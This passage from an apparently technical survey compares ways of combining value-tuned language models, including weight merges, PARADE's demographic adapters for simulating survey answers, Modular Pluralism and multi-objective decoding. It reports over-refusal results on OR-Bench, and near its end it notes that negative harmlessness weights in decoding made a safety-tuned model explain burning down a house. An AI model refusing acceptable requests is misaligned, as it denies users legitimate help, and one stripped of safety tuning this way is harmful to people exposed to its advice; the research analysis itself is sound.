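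MAPES's lead over the plain average also depends on few questions. Scores on the honesty part of HHH-Alignment move in steps of about 1.64 points, which implies 61 questions, so the five-point gap is about three questions. The helpfulness part is about as small, and the two parts account for half of MAPES's lead in the overall average score. TruthfulQA is a weak test for every tuned model here, since 576 of its 817 questions appear in the training pool.

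### Why the simpler merge held up

The model's divergence from all four adapters jumped immediately after the MAPES merge, and final training brought it down within a few hundred steps. Kim and Lee attribute the jump to combining weights from separate training runs. The merge rule is a more likely cause, because the plain average combines weights from the same runs and scored 46.36 without any training after the merge.

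MAPES makes large changes to the weights. Where only one of the four adapters' changes survives at a weight, MAPES applies all of it, whereas a plain average applies a quarter. Kim and Lee prove that the merged change can be no longer than the square root of the sum of the adapters' squared lengths. For four equally long changes, that limit is twice the length of one. A plain average of the four can't be longer than one of them, and it is half as long if they point in unrelated directions. The average also stays between the value-tuned models, where linear mode connectivity predicts good scores, while a merge that takes a different adapter's change at each weight can land outside that region.

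The pattern of damage fits this explanation. The broken merge's scores collapsed on Arena-Hard and IFEval, which require the model to write, but it still beat the base model on benchmarks that only compare the probabilities of ready-made answers. It had apparently kept much of what the adapters learned about which answers are better but lost the ability to produce them. Halving the merged change and testing again without final training would show whether the change was simply too big.

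Elaborate merges do not always need further training to repair them. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) merged models with no training afterwards. One of their methods, TIES, trims changes and resolves conflicting signs in much the same way as MAPES. It left Llama-3's conversation score almost unchanged (8.20, against 8.25 for the starting model).

### Merging compared with mixing the data

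Yang and colleagues tested whether merging models balances helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness better than the usual approach of tuning one model on mixed data. They grouped ten preference data sets by the qualities the labels covered, tuned one model per group, and merged the five models in a dozen ways. They compared the merges with three methods of mixing the data. They summarized the results as the percentage gain over the starting model, averaged over the three values.

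| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best data mixture | +10.16% | +1.53% |
| Plain average | +7.39% | +0.04% |
| Average in the style of rewarded soups | +9.60% | −0.16% |
| TSVM | +13.00% | +2.45% |
| RESM | +14.97% | +3.36% |

TSVM splits each layer's difference matrix into components, keeps the strongest and rotates them so that components from different models don't overlap. RESM, Yang and colleagues' own refinement, gives more influence to models with unusually large changes in a layer and varies the number of components by layer. Unlike the averages, both methods beat the best data mixture.

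Most of RESM's gain on Llama-3 comes from OR-Bench, which tests whether a model wrongly refuses acceptable requests. RESM raised helpfulness by 1.41%, honesty by 8.79% and harmlessness by 34.72%. The harmlessness figure combines OR-Bench with Salad-Bench, which tests safety. The OR-Bench score rose from 26.97 to 69.27 while the Salad-Bench score fell from 91.16 to 89.92, so the merged model improved mainly by refusing fewer acceptable requests. It was also slightly less helpful than the best data mixture (59.62 against 60.35).

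On Mistral, the values conflicted more. Tuning for honesty lowered the harmlessness score from 76.38 to 72.40, and tuning for harmlessness lowered the honesty score from 62.17 to 59.00. No merge restored honesty to 62.17, although the best data mixture came close.

### Good scores on every value, and people who disagree

These merges pass what Sorensen and colleagues call a multi-objective benchmark, which reports a model's score on each of several objectives separately and ranks all models on the Pareto front joint first. On Qwen2.5-7B, full MAPES beats the base model on all eight scores, but the plain average beats full MAPES on one of the two TruthfulQA scores.

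Serving several values with one fixed merge is a real achievement when the values are compatible. Suppose a tenant asks whether her landlord can keep the deposit. An honest reply might say only that it depends on the lease, and a reply meant to please her might promise her the money. A better reply explains the usual rule, identifies the clause that could change it and drafts a letter. It scores higher on both honesty and helpfulness, and no user has reason to prefer either of the others.

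Suppose a city-centre resident and a commuting driver ask whether the city should expand car-free streets. A reply that argues for expansion can use accurate figures, admit what is uncertain and follow every instruction in the prompt, and so can a reply that argues for keeping current access. Both could get top scores on all four of Kim and Lee's values, so a model that always argues for expansion could score as well as one that never does.

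Such scores don't show that a model has any of the three kinds of pluralism. A model could be honest and helpful while giving only one side of the argument, and so lack Overton pluralism. On steering, Kim and Lee say that the target scores in their prompts do not guarantee fine control over trade-offs, and none of their four values is a position on streets. Distributional pluralism can even lower a model's score. In the city that splits 50/30/20, a model that always answers "broad expansion" agrees with a randomly chosen resident 50% of the time. A model that matches the city's shares agrees 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time, so a test of agreement with individual raters would rank it lower.

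The data also contain little disagreement to represent. Each UltraFeedback pair has one overall verdict on which response is better. Yang and colleagues list GPT-4 Turbo as the judge for eight of their ten data sets, including UltraFeedback. The "values" in these experiments are aspects of quality as rated by one automatic judge, and the data do not record who would have disagreed.

If residents and drivers did supply the data, the MAPES merge could go badly wrong. Suppose the two groups always judge pairs about car access in opposite ways. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses exactly reverses the direction in which DPO first moves the base weights. If the two adapters end up as exact opposites, their changes sum to zero at every weight. Kim and Lee's tiebreak uses the estimated preference directions, which also cancel, so the merged change is zero and the model keeps whatever opinion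 the base model had. If the drivers' changes are slightly larger throughout, every sum takes their sign, the merge discards the residents' changes, and the result is essentially the drivers' model. A small difference in size would therefore decide which group the merge represents, though final training might soften the effect.

A fixed merge could still be chosen as a compromise. Sorensen and colleagues propose a jury-pluralistic benchmark, which models each person's ratings separately and combines them with a stated welfare function, such as the average rating or the rating of the worst-off person. On the residents' and drivers' earlier ratings, expansion with exemptions scores highest under both functions. A merge chosen this way would take both groups' ratings into account, but it would still give everyone the same answer.

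### How often values really conflict

A defender of the fixed merge can reply that most conflicts in everyday use resemble the tenant's question. People ask a model for help with letters, code and medical leaflets far more often than for its view on transport policy, and when honesty and helpfulness conflict in those tasks, a better answer usually satisfies both.

Kim and Lee's measurements support the reply for their four values. The directions that would improve the base model on each value all have positive cosines with one another, from 0.39 to 0.61, so some change to the weights improves all four at once, at least at first. At least one of the four directions differs in sign from the rest on about 71% of weights, but random signs would differ on 87.5%. Full MAPES also raised harmlessness on Qwen2.5-7B from 36.97 to 58.03 without training on it, probably because harmlessness is correlated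 with the trained values. A coefficient would have given users little control. Raising honesty's share of the plain average from 0.25 to 0.4 lowered the honesty score from 67.21 to 65.57, a difference of one question.

People who share the same values can still want to balance them differently. A children's helpline might prefer a model that refuses too often to one that sometimes gives unsafe advice, while a hospital pharmacy might prefer the opposite. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) argues that merging inherently involves trade-offs and has no single best solution. Its method uses the scores of merges already tried to decide which coefficients to try next, and returns a set of merges for practitioners to choose from. A developer who ships only one of these merges chooses the balance for both the helpline and the pharmacy.

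Developers can check for opposition between two groups before merging by calculating the cosine between them, which needs only a sample of rated pairs from each group. Kim and Lee used 128 pairs per value. If the cosine is clearly positive, some change improves the model for both groups, and one fixed merge may be enough. Residents and drivers would probably have a positive cosine on pairs about whether a reply is clear or gets the bus times right, but it could be close to −1 on pairs about closing a street.

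## The view that merged parts can reproduce a population's answers

A city council that wants to use a model to learn what residents think about car-free streets needs simulated people whose answers split the way the residents' answers do. Social scientists already use language models this way, for instance to try out survey questions before paying for interviews. Matching a population's spread of answers is called distributional pluralism, and merging models of opposed groups into one fixed model looks like a poor way to achieve it. But researchers can also merge much smaller parts, and merge them differently for each simulated person.

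The strongest evidence for this approach comes from Cao and colleagues, whose PARADE system builds a simulated respondent by adding together adapters for country, age and other attributes.

### Training the parts

PARADE describes a person by eight attributes: gender, age group, country, religion, education, marital status, employment, and urban or rural residence. In the World Values Survey (WVS), an international survey of beliefs, these attributes have 106 categories in total, so PARADE has 106 demographic adapters, which could combine into 3,421,440 profiles.

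In the first of two training stages, Cao and colleagues train one shared adapter on 12,000 examples built from 207 survey questions. They remove all information about the respondent and replace the real answer with a random option, so the model learns to reply with a valid option number but doesn't learn any opinions. They then freeze this adapter.

The second stage uses 137,680 real answers from 700 respondents. For each answer, training adjusts the respondent's eight adapters to make that answer more probable. A Brazilian woman's answers train the adapter for Brazil and the adapter for women, and a Brazilian man's answers train the adapter for Brazil again. For a profile g, each adapted layer has the weights

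W(g) = W₀ + ΔW(task) + Σ w_d ΔW(d, v),

where W₀ is the frozen base, ΔW(task) is the shared adapter, and the sum runs over the eight attributes d with their values v. The number w_d is a learned weight between 0.5 and 1.5 that all values of an attribute share, so Brazil and Japan have the same one. A penalty discourages the demographic adapters from responding to the same features of the input as the shared adapter.

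PARADE trains its eight adapters together, so they adjust to being added up. Kim and Lee, like Rame and colleagues, train each part separately and combine the parts afterwards. PARADE's results are therefore weak evidence that a developer could successfully add independently tuned models of different groups.

### Why adding might give the right answer

Cao and colleagues justify the addition with an argument from probability. Let p₀(a) be the probability of answer a when nothing is known about the person, and let pᵢ(a) be its probability among people with attribute i. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a for somebody with all m attributes is proportional to p₀(a) times the probability of finding that combination of attributes among people who answer a. Now assume that, among people who give the same answer, the attributes are independent. The probability of the combination is then a product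 with one factor per attribute, and Bayes' rule makes each factor proportional to pᵢ(a)/p₀(a). The result is

p(a | all m attributes) ∝ Πᵢ pᵢ(a) / p₀(a)^(m−1).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each attribute shifts the base model's logits, and the shift for the whole profile is the sum of the separate shifts.

Suppose 50% of a city's residents, 70% of those under thirty and 60% of renters support expanding car-free streets. The odds of support are 1 overall, 7/3 among the young and 3/2 among renters. Multiplying the last two gives 3.5, so the formula predicts that 78% of young renters support expansion.

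The independence assumption can fail badly. Suppose that 70% of students also support expansion, and that the students are exactly the people under thirty. The right answer for young students is then 70%, but the formula counts the same shift twice and gives 84%. Real attributes overlap less than this, but country overlaps with religion, and age with marital status. The formula also leaves out opinions that belong only to a combination of attributes, such as a view common among rural graduates but rare among other graduates and other rural people.

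Cao and colleagues don't claim that the assumption holds exactly. Training the adapters together should reduce double counting, since two adapters that always appear together have to share one shift. PARADE also relies on a second approximation, because the argument is about logits and PARADE adds weights. Adding adapters adds their effects exactly at a single layer with a fixed input, but the later layers are nonlinear, so the effects on the output may not add exactly.

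### How closely the simulated answers matched

Cao and colleagues tested PARADE on 51 WVS questions and 100 respondents that it had not seen in training, and repeated the test with five different draws of respondents. They also tested it on SocioBench, a benchmark built from another international survey, with 114 new questions and 1,000 new respondents. For each question, they compared each answer's share of the simulated responses with its share among the real respondents.

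The study compared PARADE with six alternatives. The simplest were the unmodified model and the same model with the respondent's profile in the prompt. SimVBG, which also needs no training, turns the profile into a backstory and works through the question in several steps before picking an answer. The single LoRA is one adapter trained on everybody's answers without information about who gave them. MixLoRA has several adapters and chooses among them based only on the text.

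*CuMA* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the remaining alternative, a system of the same name with eight adapters and a router. The router is a small network that takes as input the text and a description of the person, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". It picks the two most suitable adapters and sets their coefficients, so CuMA also builds different merges for different people.

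The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence, where lower is better.

| Method | WVS, Llama-3.1-8B | WVS, Qwen3.5-9B | WVS, Ministral-3-8B | SocioBench, Llama-3.1-8B | SocioBench, Qwen3.5-9B | SocioBench, Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.458 | 0.447 | 0.479 | 0.492 | 0.491 | 0.484 |
| Profile in the prompt | 0.361 | 0.336 | 0.296 | 0.319 | 0.357 | 0.339 |
| SimVBG | 0.281 | 0.224 | 0.234 | 0.286 | 0.233 | 0.173 |
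| Single LoRA | 0.334 | 0.365 | 0.353 | 0.432 | 0.425 | 0.431 |
| MixLoRA | 0.315 | 0.347 | 0.326 | 0.408 | 0.419 | 0.421 |
| CuMA | 0.247 | 0.249 | 0.204 | 0.320 | 0.316 | 0.286 |
| PARADE | 0.181 | 0.195 | 0.115 | 0.244 | 0.196 | 0.200 |

PARADE came closest in five of the six columns. Its match is still far from exact, since a divergence of 0.181 corresponds to a Jensen-Shannon distance of about 0.43.

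On SocioBench, SimVBG had the best scores with Ministral on all three measures of distribution that Cao and colleagues report. With Llama, it also had a lower Kullback-Leibler divergence than PARADE (5.511 against 6.145). So a method that merges nothing can sometimes better match the share of people who gave each answer. But SimVBG was worse at predicting individuals. It chose the respondent's actual answer 34.2% of the time with Ministral, against 37.9% for PARADE, and 31.1% of the time with Llama, against 38.0% for PARADE.

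Cao and colleagues retrained the Ministral version of PARADE without each of its components in turn and tested the results on the WVS. The divergence rose from 0.115 to 0.159 without the learned attribute weights, to 0.171 without the shared adapter and to 0.188 without the penalty. All three versions still beat CuMA. Removing the demographic adapters raised the divergence to 0.579, worse than the unmodified model, but that comparison isn't informative because the remaining model was trained only on random answers.

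The score of 0.115 may be partly due to a lucky choice of penalty strength. On validation data, the divergence was 0.118 at the chosen strength of 0.3, but 0.164 at 0.2 and 0.189 at 0.5. With Llama, it stayed between 0.172 and 0.187 at every strength tried. All five test repetitions used the same trained model, so they don't show how much the score varies between training runs.

Cao and colleagues also tested PARADE on people whose combination of eight attributes never occurred in training, although each attribute did. On the WVS, the divergence barely changed (0.182 with Llama and 0.199 with Qwen). This is good evidence that the parts can be reused. However, Cao and colleagues held out 1,000 WVS respondents from training, and 915 people qualified for this test. If those 915 were among the held-out respondents, nearly everyone in the main test also had an unseen combination, and the two tests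 hardly differ.

### Where the spread comes from

Each profile has its own merged model, so PARADE's pooled answers could vary because one model gives different answers when asked repeatedly, or because different people's models give fixed but different answers. Which of these happened depends on decoding, the rule for turning a model's probabilities into an answer. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable answer, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.

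The results from Cao and colleagues suggest that they used greedy decoding, though they don't state their decoding rule. They report two error measures, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean absolute error compares each simulated answer with that person's real answer. The earth mover's distance measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn the simulated distribution into the real one. If every simulated person gives the same answer, the two measures are equal, because every real answer has to move to that one option. For the single LoRA on the WVS, they were nearly equal, at 0.320 and 0.318 with Qwen and 0.308 and 0.306 with Ministral. For PARADE with Llama, they were 0.284 and 0.172, so its answers did vary.

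The single LoRA learned from hundreds of people who answered the same questions differently, so its probabilities should have been spread over several options, and sampling would have produced varied answers. The evidence is stronger for the version of PARADE without demographic adapters, which learned only random answers. Sampling from it should have spread its answers almost evenly over the options. Instead, its Kullback-Leibler divergence was 16.5 bits, which happens only when a model never gives most of the answers that people gave.

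The spread in PARADE's answers therefore almost certainly comes from having many merges, and the result supports a system that builds merges on demand. A fixed merge of all 106 adapters would have one most probable answer to each question and, under the same decoding, would give everybody that answer, as the single LoRA more or less did.

Greedy decoding hid whatever spread the single LoRA had learned, so the gap between 0.334 and 0.181 may exaggerate what composition adds. PARADE also cannot represent disagreement between people with the same profile. If every profile in a city favours expansion by 55% to 45%, each merged model answers "expand", and the simulated city is unanimous. By a rough calculation from PARADE's Kullback-Leibler divergence on the WVS using Llama (4.9 bits), about a fifth of real respondents gave an answer that the simulation never gave to the same question. For the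 single LoRA, the share was about half.

PARADE matched individuals' answers on the WVS about as often as the single LoRA did (48.4% against 48.1% with Llama). Assigning answers at random in the true proportions would match individuals less often than giving everyone the most popular answer. PARADE's adapters must therefore have assigned many of the less popular answers to the right people, rather than at random.

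### Drawing a model at random

A developer can get a population's shares without merging anything. Suppose she has one model of city-centre residents and one of commuting drivers, and that residents make up 60% of the city. At the start of each conversation, she picks the residents' model with probability 0.6 and the drivers' model with probability 0.4. Over many conversations, the probability of answer y is

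0.6 P(residents)(y) + 0.4 P(drivers)(y),

which is exactly the mixture that describes the city. The chosen model has to sample its answers. Under greedy decoding, it would give only its own group's most popular one.

Errors in the models carry over to the pooled answers but do not grow. If each model's answers are within a total variation distance of 0.1 from its group's, the pooled answers are within 0.1 of the city's. Pooling this way requires keeping one adapter per group and switching between them.

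Drawing once per conversation also keeps each simulated person's opinions together. Suppose that half the city wants both car-free streets and more cycle lanes, and the other half wants neither. If the developer draws one model per conversation, half the simulated people want both and half want neither. If she draws again for each question, the share for each question is still correct, but a quarter of the simulated people want car-free streets without cycle lanes and another quarter want the reverse, though nobody in the city holds either combination.

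Including merges in a random draw of models adds compromise answers, which improves the match to a population only if people hold those compromise views in the right numbers. Take the earlier case of two equal groups, in which residents always choose A, drivers always choose C and the equal merge always answers B, the compromise. If the developer draws the residents' model, the drivers' model and the equal merge a third of the time each, the answers split evenly among A, B and C. The city splits evenly between A and C, so the total variation is 0.33. Drawing only the two original models, half the time each, gives 0, and using only the merge gives 1.

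PARADE also draws merges, but it bases each one on a real respondent in the survey sample instead of choosing the coefficients at random. The survey therefore determines how often each merge appears. A merge for a young Brazilian woman represents someone who belongs to all of those groups, whereas the equal merge of residents and drivers may not represent any real person.

### One model trained on everybody's answers

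Researchers disagree about whether a population needs many models. Sun and colleagues argue that a single set of weights trained on conflicting groups suffers "Mean Collapse" and settles on an average that represents nobody. They prove a version of this for models whose outputs form a single cluster, such as a bell curve. For example, if policies A, B and C are at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and half the city chooses A while the other half chooses C, the bell curve that fits best is centred on B, which nobody chose.

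But a language model that picks from a list of options can give A and C a probability of one half each and B none, which a bell curve can't do. Standard training on all the answers, without group labels, pushes one model toward the population's shares, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those shares. The theorem therefore doesn't show that one model must fail on survey questions. Sun and colleagues do have evidence that separate adapters help in practice. On a test built from the WVS, CuMA predicted 50.46% of answers with Llama, against 45.25% for a model with all its weights tuned on the combined data.

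Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained one model to reproduce the distribution of a group's answers. Their data set, SubPOP, contains 3,229 training questions from the Pew Research Center's panel of Americans, with the answer shares of 22 groups defined by traits such as region, income, party and religion. The prompt names a group and asks a question, and the model's probabilities for the option letters are its prediction of the group's answer shares. Training minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the real shares to these probabilities. One pass through the model gives the full distribution without repeated sampling.

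The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, measures how far a model's answers are from the group's, so lower is better. On about 500 questions from surveys left out of training, an even split over the options scored 0.178. Llama-2-7B with the group named in the prompt scored 0.173, hardly any better, and 0.106 after training. Modular Pluralism, which combines separately tuned community models, scored 0.285. A fresh sample of the same people would differ from the original by about 0.031, so the trained model was still well short of the best possible score. On 133 questions from a different organisation's survey, training cut the distance from 0.206 to 0.121.

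When Suh and colleagues trained a model only on each group's most popular answer, it matched the group's answers much less closely than when they trained it on the full distribution. Group models built from preference data may have the same problem, because these data usually record a winner and leave out how many people disagreed.

Their model needs a prompt that names a group, so it is not a group-blind model of the whole country. To predict a population's answers, a developer would ask about each group and average the predictions, weighted by population share. Wu and Bodhwani point out that the groups must not overlap, so she could combine the income brackets if they cover everyone but couldn't add Southerners to Democrats. This method averages the probabilities themselves, so it gives the mixture directly.

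Neither study compares the two approaches. Cao and colleagues could compare them using models they already have, by reading the single LoRA's probabilities for each option instead of taking its top answer. If those probabilities came close to the survey shares, one LoRA would be enough to match a population on questions like these. PARADE's advantage would then be in simulating particular kinds of people. Both studies use only multiple-choice questions, so a good match doesn't show that the same models would express a population's range of views in an essay or a conversation.

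### When the total is right and the groups are wrong

PARADE's population-matching scores pool all the respondents to a question, which can hide serious errors. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two equal groups choose option A with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a model that swaps these probabilities still matches the total perfectly. The same mistake can happen with random drawing. If a developer accidentally swaps the drivers' and residents' model files, half of all conversations still come from each model, so no check on the total will find the error.

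Checking individual answers would reveal whether a model had swapped the two groups' probabilities. In the example, a model with the right probabilities agrees with a randomly chosen member of the group 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A model with the swapped probabilities agrees 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, which is worse than chance. PARADE's accuracy on individuals makes a complete swap very unlikely, but it can't rule out smaller errors that cancel between groups.

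Wu and Bodhwani present their example as a mathematical possibility, but *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports a measured case, from an evaluation of a survey simulator built on a LoRA adapter, using 1,392 respondents. The earth mover's distance between simulated and real answers was 0.17 for all respondents together, but 0.27 for conservatives, 0.22 for independents and 0.31 for liberals. Weighted by size, the three groups average 0.25, so part of the error within the groups disappeared when the researchers pooled them.

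Small groups give noisier estimates, which raises their distances somewhat, but size alone can't explain this result. The 434 respondents aged 55 to 69 had a distance of 0.18, while the 365 liberals had 0.31. A research team that checked only age and gender, where no group's distance exceeded 0.20, would have missed the simulator's larger errors among political groups.

Suh and colleagues avoid the cancellation by measuring each group against its own answers and then averaging the distances. For each of the 22 groups, training closed between 38% and 54% of the gap between the prompted model and the best possible score. They also checked that the group's name steers the model. Among real people, groups that differ more in education also differ more in their answers. The trained model's predictions reproduced this pattern, unlike the untrained model's.

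*Population Fidelity* (2026) routinely makes this check by recomputing all its scores using only the answers of one country, sex, age group, education level or other category. PARADE could go through part of this test without new training. Cao and colleagues score whole questions because complete eight-part profiles are too rare to give stable shares, and 100 respondents spread over as many as 66 countries are too few for a score per country. But their data have only two genders and three age groups, and the five draws of respondents would give each group a reasonable sample.

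## The view that differing values should stay in separate models

A developer can pick one group's model at random for each conversation, with each group's odds equal to its share of the population. This reproduces the population's mix of values without averaging any weights, because the developer still has the separate models and can decide how to use them. Some researchers therefore leave each value-tuned model unchanged and combine the models' outputs.

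The best argument for keeping differing values in separate models is that the three forms of pluralism need three different operations. An Overton reply collects every group's view, a steered reply uses only one, and a distributional model adds up the groups' probabilities in proportion to their size. Averaging the models' weights does none of these directly, whereas a developer with separate models can pick the operation that fits the request. She can also check each model's output, so if drivers complain that the system misrepresents them, she can see whether the fault lies in the drivers' model or in how she combined it with the others.

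### One system with three ways of combining

In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) built an early system aimed at all three forms. It has one large general model and six smaller community models. Each community model is a copy of Mistral-7B with a LoRA adapter trained on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from either news or social media. The system needs only the large model's text and token probabilities, so, unlike merging, it can use a commercial model whose weights the developer can't see.

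Each community model first writes a comment on the user's question. What happens next depends on the form of pluralism.

For Overton pluralism, the large model receives all the comments and writes one reply that draws on them. For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the attribute the user asked for, then answers on the basis of that comment alone. For distributional pluralism, it answers a multiple-choice question once per comment, which gives a separate distribution dᵢ each time. The final distribution is

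d = Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ,

where wᵢ is the community's share of the population. This is the mixture defined earlier.

Suppose that, after reading the residents' comment on car-free streets, the large model gives broad expansion (A) 80%, exemptions (B) 15% and current access (C) 5%. After reading the drivers' comment, it gives 10%, 30% and 60%. If residents make up 60% of the city, the system predicts 52% for A, 21% for B and 27% for C. This weighted average uses only the large model's predictions, not the community models' own probabilities. If the comments barely change the large model's predictions, the result will be close to what it would have predicted without them.

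### What the system scored

Feng and colleagues compared the system with three alternatives that use the same large model: no special instruction, an instruction to reflect diverse values, and a router that sends the question to a single community model. The table shows results for chat-tuned large models. The best alternatives' scores in the first row are derived from the gains they report.

| Test | Llama-2-13B, best alternative | Llama-2-13B, Modular Pluralism | ChatGPT, best alternative | ChatGPT, Modular Pluralism |
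|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton: relevant values covered | 23% | 29% | 19% | 29% |
| Steerable: judging a situation by a given value | 35.0% | 52.2% | 65.9% | 73.0% |
| Steerable: a US group's most common answer | 45.6% | 50.8% | 53.1% | 56.4% |
| Distributional: distance from a country's answers (lower is better) | 0.322 | 0.286 | 0.390 | 0.316 |

The Overton test uses Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of situations, each with a list of relevant values. The list for taking down the website 4chan, for instance, includes free speech. For each value, a second model checks whether any sentence of the reply expresses it. The absolute scores depend heavily on that checker. With a different one, ChatGPT's coverage was 55% instead of 29%, though Modular Pluralism still came first. Human raters and GPT-4 also judged Modular Pluralism's replies more pluralistic than the alternatives.

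The steering gains were largest for political party, as expected from community models trained on political text. The survey results show the same bias, with the distance from real answers falling most for the United States and least for Nigeria. With the untuned version of Llama-2-13B, a prompt came closer to Nigerian answers (a distance of 0.260) than the full system did (0.296). Feng and colleagues then added a seventh community model, trained on text about African culture, which cut the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7% on average and had little effect on other countries. This supports the case for separate models, because the other six did not need retraining.

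Feng and colleagues also ran a distributional test on moral dilemmas, but it is weaker evidence because they set the target at 50/50 for every ambiguous dilemma without checking how people actually divide.

The Overton mode has a more basic weakness, which is that users may never see the drivers' view, even if the drivers' model is kept intact. Feng and colleagues found that only 51.2% of the community comments had at least one sentence in the final reply that followed from them. About a third of the reply's sentences followed from no comment, so the large model had added them itself.

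### Health questions, where prompting often did better

Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025), in *VITAL*, tested the system on health questions with eight large models, including newer ones such as Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. They drew the questions from existing collections such as Value Kaleidoscope and used an automatic filter to select the ones about health. Human checkers agreed with the filter about 80% of the time.

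Prompting the large model to reflect diverse values gave higher Overton coverage than Modular Pluralism for all eight chat-tuned models and six of the eight untuned ones. Averaged over the chat-tuned models, replies covered 30.5% of the relevant values with that prompt, 26.1% with no special instruction, and 20.1% with Modular Pluralism.

Part of the gap comes from length. The checker assesses one sentence at a time, so longer replies have more chances to score. ChatGPT wrote 11.6 sentences on average when prompted and 5.2 when summarising comments. Dividing coverage by the number of sentences puts Modular Pluralism slightly ahead for six of the eight chat-tuned models. But this correction favours Modular Pluralism too much, because later sentences in a reply tend to repeat values it has already covered. In side-by-side comparisons, human raters and GPT-4 also preferred the prompted replies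 to Modular Pluralism's more often than they preferred any other method's.

Values are lost both when the community models write their comments and when the large model summarizes them. When somebody with one kidney considers donating it, none of the comments mentions autonomy or religious belief, so the summary couldn't include them. But all six comments together covered 47.8% of the values, more than twice what the replies covered. This measure favors longer texts, but Shetty and colleagues also found that the large model's summary depended on the order of the comments.

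They then replaced the six community models with an ordinary Mistral-7B that played six roles, such as a community health worker or an environmental activist. Comments from the six roles covered 44.2% of the values, and comments from ten roles covered 49.4%. So for collecting views on health, separately trained models added little that a prompt couldn't supply.

The steering results were mixed. With all three chat-tuned Llama-2 models, Modular Pluralism judged health situations by a given value better than the plain or prompted model did. With the other five models, the plain or prompted version did better, sometimes by a wide margin (68.2% against 41.8% for Llama-3). Newer models may follow instructions well enough to need less help, but that can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT did better with Modular Pluralism than with prompting on the general collection (73.0% against 65.9%)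 and worse on health (47.0% against 69.8%).

The system did best in its distributional mode, which doesn't require summarising. On moral dilemmas about health, it came closest to the target for four of the eight chat-tuned models, but the untuned models, given no instruction, usually came even closer.

Wu and Bodhwani cite Modular Pluralism and *VITAL* as work that pursues several forms of pluralism at once. But their table of the field includes only claims tied to the measured views of actual people, and it lists both under steerable and distributional pluralism but not Overton. A list of relevant values shows what a reply could mention, not that any group holds them.

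### Combining predictions one token at a time

Modular Pluralism combines finished comments or answers. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combine models while they write. Their method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), starts from one model per objective, as rewarded soups does, but doesn't average the weights. At each step, every model gives its probabilities for the next token, and the system picks the token s with the highest value of

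Πᵢ Pᵢ(s)^wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the user's priority for objective i and the priorities sum to one.

Suppose a tenant asks whether her landlord can keep the deposit, and the reply so far is "Your landlord". An honesty-tuned model gives "may" a probability of 0.5 and "can't" 0.1, while a model tuned to please gives "may" 0.3 and "can't" 0.6. With equal priorities, "may" scores √(0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.39 and "can't" scores √(0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.24, so the reply continues with "may". Both models then predict the next token from the same text.

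The rule follows from the way developers usually tune models. They maximize a reward minus a penalty, of strength β, on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model P₀. The best model for reward Rᵢ is then

Pᵢ(y) ∝ P₀(y) exp(Rᵢ(y)/β).

The best model for the user's blend, Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ, has the same form, with the blend replacing Rᵢ. Because the priorities wᵢ sum to one, P₀ can go inside the product, and the result is proportional to Πᵢ Pᵢ(y)^wᵢ. A developer can therefore serve any blend of the rewards without further training or the reward models.

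MOD multiplies the models' output distributions into a geometric pool, which suits a user who wants a compromise between rewards but doesn't represent a population. Because MOD also decodes greedily, it improves steering but can't make a model's answers split the way a city's residents' answers do.

The derivation also assumes that each model is the best possible for its own reward under the same penalty, which real models only approximate. It applies to whole replies, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing token by token may lower quality.

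### How large the advantage over merging is

Shi and colleagues' main result is that MOD scored 12.8% higher than weight merging when three objectives had equal priority. They tuned three copies of LLaMA2-7B, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and combined them either by MOD or by averaging the models' weights with the user's priorities as coefficients. The table below also includes two rows from the same results, for settings that put most of the weight on humour, and the humour-tuned model by itself. The last column is the plain average of the three scores.

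| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD, equal priorities | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Merge, equal coefficients | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| MOD, 80% humour | −0.09 | 0.48 | 1.55 | 0.65 |
| Merge, 80% humour | 0.00 | 0.41 | 1.43 | 0.61 |
| Humour-tuned model alone | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |

MOD's 12.8% lead over the merge is a gap of 0.05 on a scale with an arbitrary zero. If every score were one point higher, the same gap would be under 4%. A user who wanted the highest average would choose neither method with equal priorities, because the humour-tuned model alone easily scores higher. The three reward models use different scales, so equal priorities don't give the three values equal importance. Choosing the coefficients by score, as rewarded soups does, would raise the merge from 0.39 to at least 0.61 and MOD to 0.65, which would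 cut the lead to about 5%.

MOD scored higher than the merge on seven of the ten blends that Shi and colleagues report. The merge scored higher on the other three, in which helpfulness had 40% to 80% of the weight. They also found MOD ahead on every pair of objectives in this task. With a different data set, they found it ahead by 1.6 to 4.7 points on the average of five qualities under each of four training penalties. MOD seems modestly better than merging overall, but retraining for the chosen blend still beat it at balancing harmlessness with humour.

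MOD can also combine models that merging can't. Weight averaging requires models with the same architecture and starting weights, while MOD requires only that they split text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models tuned for safety and general quality. One combination scored higher than the coding model at coding (45.1 against 41.7) and had a lower toxicity score (0.58 against 5).

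MOD works even with negative weights. When Shi and colleagues gave harmlessness a weight of −2 or lower, the merged model could only repeat one word, whereas MOD fluently answered a question about how to burn down a house. This precise control also lets anyone who can set the weights turn a model tuned for safety into a source of dangerous advice.

### Why the best model may lie outside the merges

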